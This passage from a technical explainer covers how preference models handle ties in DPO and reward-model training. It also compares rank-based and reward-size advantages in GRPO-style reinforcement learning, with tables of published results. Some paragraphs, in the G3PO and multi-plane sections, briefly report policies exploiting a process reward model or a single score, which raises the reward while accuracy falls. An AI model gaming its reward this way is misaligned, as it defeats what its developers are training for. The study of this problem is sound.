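P(B wins) = b / (b + νa)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)ab / [(a + νb)(b + νa)]

The last line is 1 minus the other two, written over a common denominator. When ν is 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Rao-Kupper is also the simplest case of ordinal regression, with three grades ("better", "tie" and "worse") and one threshold on each side of zero.

Davidson started from a different requirement, that the ratio of A's wins to B's wins should equal the ratio of their strengths. Bradley-Terry satisfies it, but Rao-Kupper does not. Davidson also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, so that ties become rare when one side is much stronger. The three outcomes then have weights of a, b and 2ν√(ab), and dividing each by their sum gives its probability:

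P(A wins) = a / [a + b + 2ν√(ab)]

P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / [a + b + 2ν√(ab)]

In Davidson's model, ν is a separate parameter, and setting it to 0 gives Bradley-Terry. Chen and colleagues assume that two equally good answers tie half the time, so ν is 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson. The table shows the case where A is three times as strong as B.

| Model | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
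| Bradley-Terry | 75% | 25% | – |
| Rao-Kupper | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Davidson | 40% | 13% | 46% |

A wins five times as often as B under Rao-Kupper, but three times as often under the other two models. When ν is 1, Davidson's model is equivalent to running two independent Bradley-Terry comparisons, each with half the reward gap. A wins if it wins both comparisons, and a split result is a tie.

### How DPO learns from ties

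Chen and colleagues replace the reward gap in these formulas with DPO's implicit reward gap and call the resulting methods DPO-RK and DPO-D. For a pair with a winner, both methods widen the gap, as ordinary DPO does. For a tie, they minimize −ln P(tie), which pulls the gap towards zero from either side.

Suppose two tied answers have a gap of 1. If the developer labels the higher-scoring answer as the winner, ordinary DPO pushes the gap up with a force of 0.27. DPO-RK pushes it down with a force of 0.37, DPO-D with 0.12, and a split label with 0.23. At a gap of −1, the last three methods push the gap up with the same forces. As the gap grows, the downward force approaches 1 for DPO-RK and ½ for DPO-D and the split label.

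When two answers have equal implicit rewards, training has changed both probabilities by the same factor. If the reference policy produces one answer twice as often as the other, a policy that learns the tie perfectly will still produce it twice as often. Ties therefore keep the policy close to the reference.

To test this on translation, Chen and colleagues generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries, they treated the pair that an earlier DPO model scored most closely as the tie for each prompt, so human annotators did not label the ties in either task.

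In these tests, adding the tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring answer as the winner, made the results worse at nearly every distance from the reference policy. DPO-RK and DPO-D, which model ties, used the same pairs without this drop in quality. Their best output was about as good as that of ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, and their policies stayed closer to the reference.

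The policies also treated new translation pairs differently. With β at 0.1, ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs gave new clear pairs an average gap of 8.2. Its gaps for new tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, so it often strongly favoured one of two nearly equal translations. For DPO-RK, the figures were 2.9 and 1.3. The researchers also used the Rao-Kupper formula to classify new pairs as wins or ties. Ordinary DPO recognized 87% of the clear pairs and 33% of the ties, while DPO-RK recognized 75% and 72%.

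### Graded feedback and the useful share of ties

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) extends label splitting to any number of grades. Each grade becomes a number between 0 and 1, the share of people who would prefer the first answer. The paper suggests telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. The grades are then cardinal by definition, provided annotators can estimate such shares.

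Liu and colleagues assume that the labels are right on average. If 80% of people prefer A, binary labels meet this condition when 80% of them are 1 and 20% are 0. Labels with a tie option meet it when 60% are 1 and 40% are 0.5. Both sets give every reward model the same expected loss, but the variance of a single label is 0.16 in the binary set and 0.06 in the set with ties. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, graded labels never leave a reward model more room to fit noise than binary labels do.

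The researchers treated an existing reward model's preference probabilities as the true ones and drew labels from them at different levels of detail. They trained two small models on these labels and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With a tie option | 80.2% | 85.8% |
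| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the tie option. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, even exact probabilities improved accuracy by only about half a point. The simulation also guaranteed that the labels were right on average. Real annotators might say "slightly better" when 60% of people would agree, or when 90% would, and the loss would train the model toward the wrong gap.

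A further experiment varied the share of ties while keeping the total at 32,768 pairs.

| Share of ties | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

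Replacing a quarter or half of the pairs with ties improved accuracy by one or two points on the dataset used for training. It gave no consistent benefit on RewardBench, where no share of ties was clearly best. Training on ties alone fails because a constant reward fits them perfectly.

Ties did little to correct the order of answers but greatly reduced the exaggerated gaps between their rewards, which agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for DPO. Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy to measure how far the predicted probabilities were from the true ones. A model that gives every answer the same reward has a cross-entropy of 0.69. Training with 25% ties instead of none reduced cross-entropy from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. The Gemma model trained without ties ordered 94% of pairs correctly, but its predicted probabilities were far less accurate than if it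 had given every answer the same reward.

Liu and colleagues argue for splitting labels over using Rao-Kupper, because a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people declare a tie, and because each extra grade would add a threshold for developers to tune. Ordinal regression weakens the second objection, since it learns the thresholds during training. With it, developers also don't have to decide what percentage "slightly better" stands for.

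### Learning from comparisons, scoring one answer at a time

A Bradley-Terry reward model scores answers one at a time but doesn't explain its scores. An LLM judge can write a critique first, but if it only compares answers in pairs, ranking 8 answers by comparing every pair takes 28 verdicts. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on comparisons but has it critique and score one answer at a time, from 0 to 10, so 8 answers need only 8 scores.

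For each training pair, the judge writes four critiques, each with a score, for the preferred answer and four for the rejected one. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward of 1 if it exceeds the rejected answer's average score by more than a margin, and −1 otherwise. A score for the rejected answer earns 1 if it is below the preferred answer's average by more than the same margin, and −1 otherwise. The margin is 0 if annotators called the preferred answer "better" and 1 if they called it "much better". GRPO then makes the judge more likely to produce the critiques and scores that earned higher rewards.

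Suppose the preferred answer receives scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the rejected answer averages 6. If the label is "better", the 7s and the 8 earn a reward of 1, but if it is "much better", only the 8 does.

Song and colleagues compared this method with others on the same 21,000 pairs, using a model with 32 billion parameters.

| Method | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 70.7 | 67.1 | 68.9 |
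| Bradley-Terry | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Judge that compares two answers | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

IRPM nearly matched the judge that compares answers, and both did clearly better than the models that output only a number. Training with squared error gave the worst results, but this doesn't contradict the HelpSteer2 result, because the training data were graded comparisons rather than separately collected ratings.

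Using preference strength as the reward itself failed. In one variant, each score earned more reward the further it was, in the right direction, from the other answer's scores. The judge kept widening the gaps after it had the order right, and training collapsed. Using strength only to set the margin raised the average on the two benchmarks from 72.9 to 74.0 in a smaller model. Adding back the weak preferences that Song and colleagues had filtered out lowered the average from 72.9 to 70.7. The training rule treats every pair as having a winner, so this drop is consistent with the finding that near-ties harm ordinary DPO.

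Scoring answers separately also creates new ties. The 32-billion-parameter judge gave both answers in a pair the same score 8.2% of the time. Averaging two scores per answer reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%. Averaging eight scores also raised overall accuracy on four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%.

As with Bradley-Terry, adding a point to every score for one prompt would not affect training. Whether a 7 for an essay means the same as a 7 for a computer program therefore depends on the rubric in the judge's instructions and on the judge's earlier training, not on the comparisons.

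## Reward sizes versus ranks in reinforcement learning on groups of outputs

A reward affects the policy only through the advantage that the training algorithm computes from it. GRPO computes advantages from the sizes of the rewards, while GOPO uses only their order. The two algorithms are otherwise the same, so comparing them should show whether the sizes help.

### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

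GRPO computes an advantage for each answer in a group of G answers to one prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. The update applies this advantage to every token (word or part of a word) in the answer.

A larger advantage changes the policy more, within two limits. A token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by a set proportion, such as 20%, since the policy generated the group. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy.

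The blue-sky rewards of 9, 7, 6 and 2 average 6 and have a standard deviation of 2.55, so the advantages are 1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57. The relative gaps between outputs stay the same, so D still trails C by four times as much as C trails B.

The advantages don't reflect the group's overall reward level. Subtracting 11 from every reward gives −2, −4, −5 and −9, and the advantages stay the same. If a negative reward means that an answer failed, GRPO still makes the best failed answer more likely. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed answer should never have a positive advantage, and notes that this often happens early in training and on hard tasks, when most answers fail. The objection applies more to individual updates than to the long-run goal, because subtracting the mean doesn't change the direction of training when averaged over many groups. An equal push on every answer cancels out because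 the answers' probabilities must sum to one.

The advantages also don't reflect the overall spread of the rewards. Rewards of 6.09, 6.07, 6.06 and 6.02 produce the same four advantages, so a prompt whose answers get nearly equal rewards has as much influence as one whose answers get very different rewards.

### Ranks in place of rewards

Choi and colleagues introduced GOPO in February 2026. It replaces the subtraction and the division with a formula that uses only an answer's rank:

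advantage = 2 − 4 × (rank − 1) / (G − 1)

GOPO's advantage is a rescaled win rate. If an answer beats a share w of the other answers in its group, its advantage is 4w − 2. Answer B beats two of the other three, so its advantage is 0.67. GOPO therefore trains the policy to produce answers that beat the others in their group, regardless of the margin.

The table compares the two methods on the original rewards and on two versions with an outlier. In one, D's reward is −40 instead of 2. In the other, A's reward is 90 instead of 9.

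| Answer | GRPO, original rewards | GRPO, D at −40 | GRPO, A at 90 | GOPO, all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.73 | 2 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.56 | −0.52 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0.51 | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| D | −1.57 | −1.73 | −0.66 | −2 |

C, which is neutral under GRPO on the original rewards, is penalized under GOPO because it loses to two of the other three answers.

One extreme reward changes every advantage under GRPO. When D's reward is −40, the advantages of A, B and C become nearly equal. When A's reward is 90, B's advantage goes from positive to negative, although B is no worse than before. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Absolute to Relative* that Bradley-Terry training naturally produces such outliers, because widening the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected outputs always lowers the loss.

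Whether ignoring an outlier helps depends on its cause. If A's 90 is a reward model's mistake, GRPO penalizes B for no good reason. If D's −40 reflects a dangerous error, GOPO penalizes it no more than a slightly clumsy sentence that ranked last.

### GOPO's experiments

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt. The tasks were summarizing posts, chatting and following instructions, and the rewards came from existing reward models. For summaries and chat, GPT-5 compared answers from GOPO and GRPO policies trained for the same number of steps. It picked a winner on each of five criteria, and the answer that won the majority of them won the comparison.

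The table shows GOPO's win rate against GRPO, averaged over three sampling temperatures, which control how random the answers are.

| Model | Summaries, all checkpoints | Summaries, final checkpoint | Chat, all checkpoints | Chat, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 55% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 4 billion | 53% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| 8 billion | 57% | 56% | 53% | 57% |

The individual win rates range from 46% to 62%, and 22 of the 168 are below 50%. These figures don't support Choi and colleagues' conclusion that GOPO is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops. But GOPO did better on average for every model and task.

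GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the steps. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this took 100 of 200 steps on summaries and 125 of 200 on chat. At those earlier checkpoints, GOPO's win rate against the final GRPO policy was only 50% to 53% across the models and tasks. The two policies' answers were therefore about equally good when their rewards were equal, so much of GOPO's advantage seems to be faster training.

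### Whether the gain comes from a larger step

A method can train faster because it points the policy in a better direction or because it takes larger steps. GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's. The average squared advantage in a GRPO group is 1, because dividing by the standard deviation makes it so. For GOPO, it is:

4(G + 1) / [3(G − 1)]

This is 2.22 for groups of 4, 1.71 for groups of 8 and 1.51 for groups of 16, and it never falls below 1.33. In a group of 8, the typical advantage is about 31% larger than under GRPO, since √1.71 is about 1.31.

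Choi and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the squared length of the random part of the update grows in proportion to this number. They offer the larger updates as an explanation for GOPO's faster progress. But a developer could also make GRPO's updates larger by raising the learning rate, while still using the reward sizes.

The stopping rule adds to the problem. The larger models trained until GOPO's policy reached a set KL divergence from the reference policy, and GRPO stopped at the same step even if its policy had moved less. Choi and colleagues report that GOPO's KL divergence rises steeply, as expected if its updates are larger.

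Optimizers such as Adam rescale each update according to the recent size of the gradient, so they would cancel much of a uniform increase in the advantages. The increase would still change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Making every advantage 31% larger shifts that balance as much as reducing β by 24%.

Choosing a narrower range than 2 to −2 could reverse the difference in step size. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, considered ranks from 1 to −1 for groups of 24 jokes. These ranks have a standard deviation of 0.60, so they would produce smaller updates than GRPO. For groups of 8, ranks from 1.53 to −1.53 would give the same step size as GRPO. Choi and colleagues tested neither this range nor GRPO with a higher learning rate.

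Niu and colleagues' framework, RLRR (reinforcement learning with relative rewards), provides the closest thing to a control. For tasks without a correctness check, it gives the best answer a reward of 1, the worst 0, and the others evenly spaced values in between. It then applies GRPO's usual formula to these rewards. A to D get advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the average squared advantage is again 1.

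Niu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on writing tasks, using two existing reward models. The table shows overall scores on WritingBench, where a separate model grades the writing.

| Reward model | GRPO on scores | GRPO on ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM | 73.12 | 74.71 |

Ranks did better than reward sizes in all six subject areas with both reward models. The gains of 0.76 and 1.59 points are small, and the table has no error bars, but a larger step is unlikely to explain them. A newly trained reward model that directly ranks answers reached 81.33, but this is weak evidence about ranks versus sizes because the new model also had different training data.

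*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) also compares GRPO and GOPO, on maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. Both methods used the same rewards, either from an automatic check of the final answer or from a process reward model, which scores the reasoning steps.

| Reward | GRPO accuracy | GOPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 36.4% | 37.1% |
| Correct or incorrect | 37.4% | 36.0% |

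In groups without ties, GOPO's average squared advantage was about twice GRPO's in this setup, because the version of GRPO used has a slightly different standard deviation. The larger advantages did not guarantee better results. Using ranks helped a little with the learned reward but hurt with the pass-or-fail reward, which leaves many answers tied. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point could be chance.

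Together, these results suggest that ranks have a small benefit of their own when a learned reward model supplies the scores. They don't show how much of GOPO's reported gain would remain at an equal step size. A direct test would rescale GOPO's advantages to GRPO's average size and compare the policies at equal KL divergence as well as at equal numbers of training steps.

### Adding ranks to a correctness check

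For maths and code, software can often check whether an answer is correct. If every answer in a group passes, GRPO gives all of them an advantage of zero and learns nothing about which solution is better. RLRR's hybrid scheme adds a small bonus for rank:

reward = correctness + 0.1 × tanh(G / rank − 1)

Correctness is 1 or 0, and tanh levels off at 1. In a group of eight, the bonus is 0.100 for the best answer, 0.076 for the fourth and 0 for the last. It never exceeds 0.1, so every correct answer earns more than every incorrect one. The bonuses for the best and second-best answers differ by only 0.0005, compared with 0.022 for fourth and fifth place, although Niu and colleagues say the formula gives top answers a significant boost.

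These small bonuses can produce full-sized advantages. If all eight answers are correct, dividing by the standard deviation turns the bonuses into advantages from 1.12 to −1.58. To avoid discouraging correct answers, RLRR sets a minimum advantage of −0.001 for them. It also sets a maximum advantage of 0.001 for incorrect answers.

The ranking puts correct answers first, then shorter ones, comparing lengths in blocks of 2,048 tokens, and breaks any remaining ties by the reward model's preference. With an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks was 62.9% for GRPO, 65.9% for the hybrid scheme and 64.1% for ranks alone. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 53.4%, 55.4% and 55.5%.

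Most of the benefit may not come from the reward model's ranking. Niu and colleagues also tried a random order within the correct answers and within the incorrect ones. On four benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3%, the random order 37.5% and the reward model's order 38.0%, so the random order gave about 70% of the improvement over GRPO.

The limits on advantages are one possible explanation. In a group of correct answers, they leave the positive advantages alone and remove nearly all of the negative ones, so the update encourages correct answers overall. In a group of incorrect answers, they remove nearly all of the positive advantages instead, so the update discourages incorrect answers. This restores some of the information about the group's overall reward level that GRPO discards, even if the order within the group is random.

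### G3PO and the order of two rewards

G3PO, a method from Pronesti and colleagues, combines a correctness check with a process reward model. It ranks all correct answers above all incorrect ones and uses the process score to order the answers within each set. It then spaces the advantages from 2 to −2, as GOPO does, and gives exact ties their average rank.

In one illustration, an incorrect answer has the highest process score in a group of six answers. GOPO uses only the process score and gives this answer an advantage of 2. G3PO ranks it fourth, behind three correct answers, and gives it an advantage of −0.4.

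They compared this with GRPO on weighted sums of the two rewards, again on maths:

| Method | Weight on correctness | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 20% | 36.0% |
| GRPO | 50% | 37.5% |
| GRPO | 80% | 39.5% |
| G3PO | Always first | 42.1% |

Strict priority for correctness can't explain the 2.6-point difference between G3PO and GRPO with an 80% weight on correctness, though Pronesti and colleagues attribute G3PO's lead to that priority. By their own calculation, a weighted sum also puts every correct answer first if process scores lie between 0 and 1 and correctness has more than half the weight, so the two methods rank the answers in the same order.

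GRPO and G3PO space the advantages differently. Suppose two correct answers have process scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and two incorrect ones have 0.8 and 0.3. With a weight of 80% on correctness, GRPO gives them advantages of 1.09, 0.90, −0.87 and −1.11, while G3PO gives them 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. G3PO therefore separates the two correct answers much more. Its advantages are also larger overall, so the step-size problem returns. Each method was run only once, so chance could also account for some of the gap in results.

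Larger advantages do not necessarily make the policy drift further. G3PO ended with a KL divergence of 0.016, compared with 0.018 for GRPO trained on correctness and 0.024 for GOPO trained on process scores. G3PO's typical gradient was larger than GRPO's, at 0.27 compared with 0.22. However, G3PO had no extreme spikes, while GRPO's gradient peaked at almost five times its median.

Putting correctness first also reduces the loss of accuracy when a policy learns to exploit the process reward model. When training ran three times as long, the average process score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 under GRPO on the summed rewards, while accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Under G3PO, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and accuracy fell by 0.5 points. But G3PO relies entirely on the checker to judge correctness, so if the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer, that answer ranks below every accepted one, however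 good its reasoning.

### Preferences that no single score can represent

GRPO and GOPO both start with one reward per answer, so neither can represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a preference model that can represent such cycles.

The model represents each answer as a set of vectors, each in its own plane. In each plane, one answer beats another if its vector lies less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from the other's. The score is the product of the vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle between them. Three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, form a cycle in which each answer beats the next with a score of 0.87. If the plane has a weight of 1, the logistic function converts this score to a preference rate of 70%.

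For each plane, the training algorithm averages an answer's scores against the rest of its group, then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. It then sums the results across planes, using weights that depend on the prompt. Each answer still gets one advantage, but it depends on which other answers the policy produces. In a group with one A, six Bs and one C from the cycle, A has an advantage of 2, B of 0 and C of −2. If the policy then produces mostly A, C becomes the favoured answer.

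Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with this method and with GRPO on a Bradley-Terry reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 56.5% with this method and 41.9% with GRPO. This method's answers were also shorter, averaging 1,600 tokens compared with 1,893 for GRPO.

Most of the improvement came from using several planes:

| Number of planes | Length-corrected win rate |
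|---|---|
| 1 | 44.2% |
| 2 | 51.9% |
| 3 | 56.5% |
| 6 | 55.7% |

One plane is already enough to represent a cycle, so this doesn't show that cycles matter. The benefit may come from separating qualities such as accuracy and style, so that the policy can't gain much by improving only one. Umer and colleagues mainly argue that a single score encourages this kind of exploitation. When they standardized all the planes together instead of separately, the win rate fell to 52.3% and the average length rose to 2,104 tokens.

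Adding planes can also increase the step size. Three uncorrelated advantages, each with an average square of 1 and a weight of 1, add up to an advantage with an average square of 3. The learned weights could make that average smaller or larger.

The method also monitors how much each plane contributes to the variation between answers. If one plane starts to dominate, the method reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty. This adjustment made little difference in the first pass over the data, but it raised the win rate by 3.7 points by the third pass and 8.7 by the fifth. Even without it, the win rate after three passes was about 52.8%, well above GRPO's.

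### When to keep reward sizes

Ranks can favour an approach that usually wins but occasionally fails badly. Suppose a policy answers a medical question boldly three times, earning rewards of 9, 8 and 0, and cautiously twice, earning 7 and 6. The cautious answers average 6.5 and the bold ones 5.7. GRPO's advantages for the bold answers add up to −0.32, so training discourages boldness. GOPO's rank-based advantages for the same answers are 2, 1 and −2, which add up to 1, so training encourages boldness.

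Reward sizes are worth keeping when the gaps between them have a known meaning and the developer cares about the average. Such rewards include the share of tests a program passes, or a carefully collected price for each improvement. Sizes are also worth keeping when rare failures are much worse than ordinary ones, provided the reward model can recognize those failures.

The gaps between learned rewards can also be useful. Ajayi and Mitra treated the gaps between jokes' ratings as a measure of preference strength, so they kept them in their GRPO variant. For one headline, the top four of 24 jokes had ratings of 1053.4, 1053.3, 1053.1 and 1019.2. GOPO would place these jokes at equal intervals, although the first three ratings are almost the same and the fourth is clearly lower. The experiment can't show whether keeping the gaps helped, because the GRPO variant did no better than supervised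 fine-tuning.

A developer who wants to keep more information than GRPO does can subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) examines this change. Suppose the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. On one prompt, the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 2.5, so noise accounts for only 4% of the variance in rewards. On another, true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, and noise accounts for 96%. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both prompts equal influence, even though the second's rewards vary almost entirely because of noise. Without the division, the second prompt's advantages are about a fifth as large as the first's.

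In the paper's experiments with a Bradley-Terry reward model, skipping the division improved the answers' quality and diversity. With sparse, noise-free rewards, it made little difference. The Bradley-Terry result seems to conflict with GOPO, which discards the spread completely and also reports gains with Bradley-Terry rewards. Both results can be right if the gaps between individual answers are unreliable but the overall spread still indicates which prompts have answers worth distinguishing.

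With ratings from an LLM judge, training can use a signal between full sizes and ranks. Patel and Wang (2026) found in *ODRPO* that judges' scores on scales such as 1 to 10 vary with the wording of the prompt and from one sample to the next, and that one noisy score can distort the mean and standard deviation for the whole group. Taking a majority vote over several scores can help but takes a lot of compute. Their method splits each score into yes-or-no thresholds, such as whether it is at least 5 or at least 8. Adding up the yes answers would recover the original scale, so any benefit must come from processing the thresholds separately. With Qwen models of 4 and 7 billion parameters, the method often beat the alternatives, by up to 14.8% in relative terms on a test of factual grounding and up to 7.5% on AlpacaEval.

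## When many outputs in a group are tied or nearly tied

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy still applies, so the group's only effect is to pull the policy back towards the reference, as Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*.

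### How often every answer gets the same reward

Suppose a checker marks each answer as a pass or a fail, and the policy passes with probability p. All G answers in a group get the same reward with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If answers are graded pass or fail and each passes independently with probability p, the chance that all 8 answers in a group get the same grade is 0.8% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9 and 92% when p is 0.99. Pass rates of 0.1 and 0.01 give the same figures as 0.9 and 0.99. Doubling the group to 16 answers lowers the 43% to 19% but the 92% only to 85%. Ties are therefore most common on prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves.

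Tied groups make up much of a typical training run. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained six Qwen2.5 models on maths problems of medium difficulty, with 8 answers per problem. Between 28% and 45% of groups were tied, depending on the model, and the largest model had the lowest rate. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, all the answers failed in 25% of groups and all passed in 15%.

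Ties can also become more common as training continues. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tied groups in 59% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late, and the policy generated more than 46 million tokens for groups that provided no learning signal. When Hu and colleagues trained agents that operate phone apps, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48% during training.

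He et al. report that the share of tied groups in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy across 245 training setups. But the setups differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which also affect accuracy in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show how much the ties reduced accuracy.

A zero advantage is not a mistake in itself, since subtracting the group's average reward doesn't change the long-run direction of training. But it wastes the computing time spent generating the group's answers, which is usually the most time-consuming part of training.

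### Spending samples on prompts with mixed results

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, generates answers for more prompts than it needs and discards the prompts whose answers all passed or all failed. Every group in the update then has mixed results, but the discarded answers still take as much compute to generate.

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pilot-Commit, a method meant to avoid this waste. It first generates a few answers per prompt, such as 16 from a budget of 64. Only prompts with a pass rate between 12.5% and 75% in this pilot receive the other 48. The range favours hard prompts because they tend to become more informative as the policy improves, while easy ones become less so.

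Mixed results are worth seeking because GRPO's signal is strongest when half the answers in a group pass. If a share p of the group passes, the sum of the positive advantages divided by the group size is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.50 when 4 of 8 answers pass and 0.33 when 7 of 8 pass.

Kim and colleagues counted how many answers each method had to generate to reach the same accuracy on maths benchmarks. With 64 or 128 answers per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many as Pilot-Commit. With 16 per prompt, it needed 1.0 to 1.4 times as many. In these tests, DAPO's resampling used more answers than it saved. DAPO needed more answers than GRPO in all six settings where it reached the target accuracy, and it missed the target in the other two.

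*Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces AERO, a method that generates 8 answers per prompt. If all 8 fail, it generates 2 more at a time until one passes or the budget runs out. It also drops many of the failed answers from the update. AERO used about 48% less total compute than GRPO, with the same or slightly better accuracy. One drawback is that when a prompt needs extra attempts to get a pass, it contributes one pass and one failure whether the pass took 9 attempts or 16, so the update no longer reflects how rare the pass was.

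### Using the level of the reward when all answers tie

A group of eight passes gets the same advantages as a group of eight failures, even though the results are opposite. Several methods distinguish the two by comparing the answers with something outside the group.

The simplest version, from Hu and colleagues, adds two fixed rewards, 0 and 1, when calculating the group's average and standard deviation. If all 8 answers pass, the average becomes 0.9, the standard deviation becomes 0.3, and each answer gets an advantage of 0.33 before any further scaling. If all 8 fail, each gets −0.33. AERO starts by assuming that all pass rates are equally likely, so after 8 passes in 8 it estimates the pass rate as (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), which is also 0.9.

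AVSPO, the method He and colleagues propose, adds more of these virtual rewards when ties are more common. If 56% of the groups in a batch are tied, each tied group of 8 gets six virtual rewards. For a group of passes, they are evenly spaced from 6/7 down to 1/7. For a group of failures, they run from 0.1 down to 0.017. The real answers get advantages of 0.73 if they passed and −0.73 if they failed. The rewards in the failed group span only a tenth of the gap between a pass and a fail, but this doesn't shrink the advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

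Reinforcing all the sampled answers equally can still improve the policy. If the policy passes 90% of the time and all eight sampled answers pass, making those eight more likely takes probability from other answers, including wrong ones. But if the policy always passes, reinforcement can only favour the correct answers that happened to be sampled.

He and colleagues compared AVSPO with DAPO and with simply dropping the tied groups, using a maths model with 7 billion parameters:

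| Method | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH | Answers generated, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.3% | 65.0% | 1.0 |
| Dropping tied groups | 66.2% | 67.1% | 1.0 |
| DAPO | 65.8% | 68.3% | 1.8 |
| AVSPO | 69.7% | 74.1% | 1.0 |

Dropping tied groups can't change the direction of an update, because their advantages are zero. If the update is an average over the remaining groups, dropping the tied ones makes it larger, which could explain the small gain.

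AVSPO's lead on MATH, a set of competition problems, is large compared with the reported errors of about 1.4 points. The results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, are harder to interpret. The model scored 86.3% before any reinforcement learning, and all four methods greatly lowered that score, though AVSPO lowered it the least.

AVSPO raised a smaller model's accuracy on MATH from 58.6% to 67.2%. Adding virtual rewards only to all-failed groups gave 63.2%, and adding them only to all-passed groups gave 60.8%, so both kinds of tied groups seem to contain useful information.

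Other methods vary the advantage from token to token. RL-ZVP bases its advantages for tied groups on entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy was when it chose each token. To test whether uncertain tokens matter more, Yu and colleagues took 2,460 correct solutions and randomly replaced either the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy or the 5% with the lowest. Replacing the high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the low-entropy ones. Entropy can therefore help to show where an answer could have gone differently, but the reward is still needed to tell whether the answer was right.

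### What ranking does with exact ties

GOPO's formula gives every answer in a group a different rank. If eight answers have equal rewards, a program that sorts them must still put one first, with an advantage of 2, and another last, with an advantage of −2.

If the program breaks ties at random, these advantages average out to zero over many groups and add only noise. Breaking ties by the order in which the policy generated the answers has the same effect, because that order has nothing to do with quality. But if the program has already sorted the answers by length, breaking ties by their position in the list would consistently favour short answers or long ones.

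Average ranks avoid the problem by giving tied answers the mean of the ranks they occupy. In a group of eight equal answers, each has rank 4.5 and an advantage of zero. Pronesti and colleagues use this rule in G3PO to avoid "spurious gradient noise".

If 3 of 8 answers pass, the passes occupy ranks 1 to 3, with an average of 2, and the failures occupy ranks 4 to 8, with an average of 6. GOPO's formula gives each pass 1.43 and each failure −0.86, while GRPO gives 1.29 and −0.77. With average ranks, both advantages are larger in magnitude than GRPO's by the same factor, 1.11.

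| Passes in a group of 8 | GRPO, pass and fail | Average ranks, pass and fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 2.00 and −0.29 |
| 3 | 1.29 and −0.77 | 1.43 and −0.86 |
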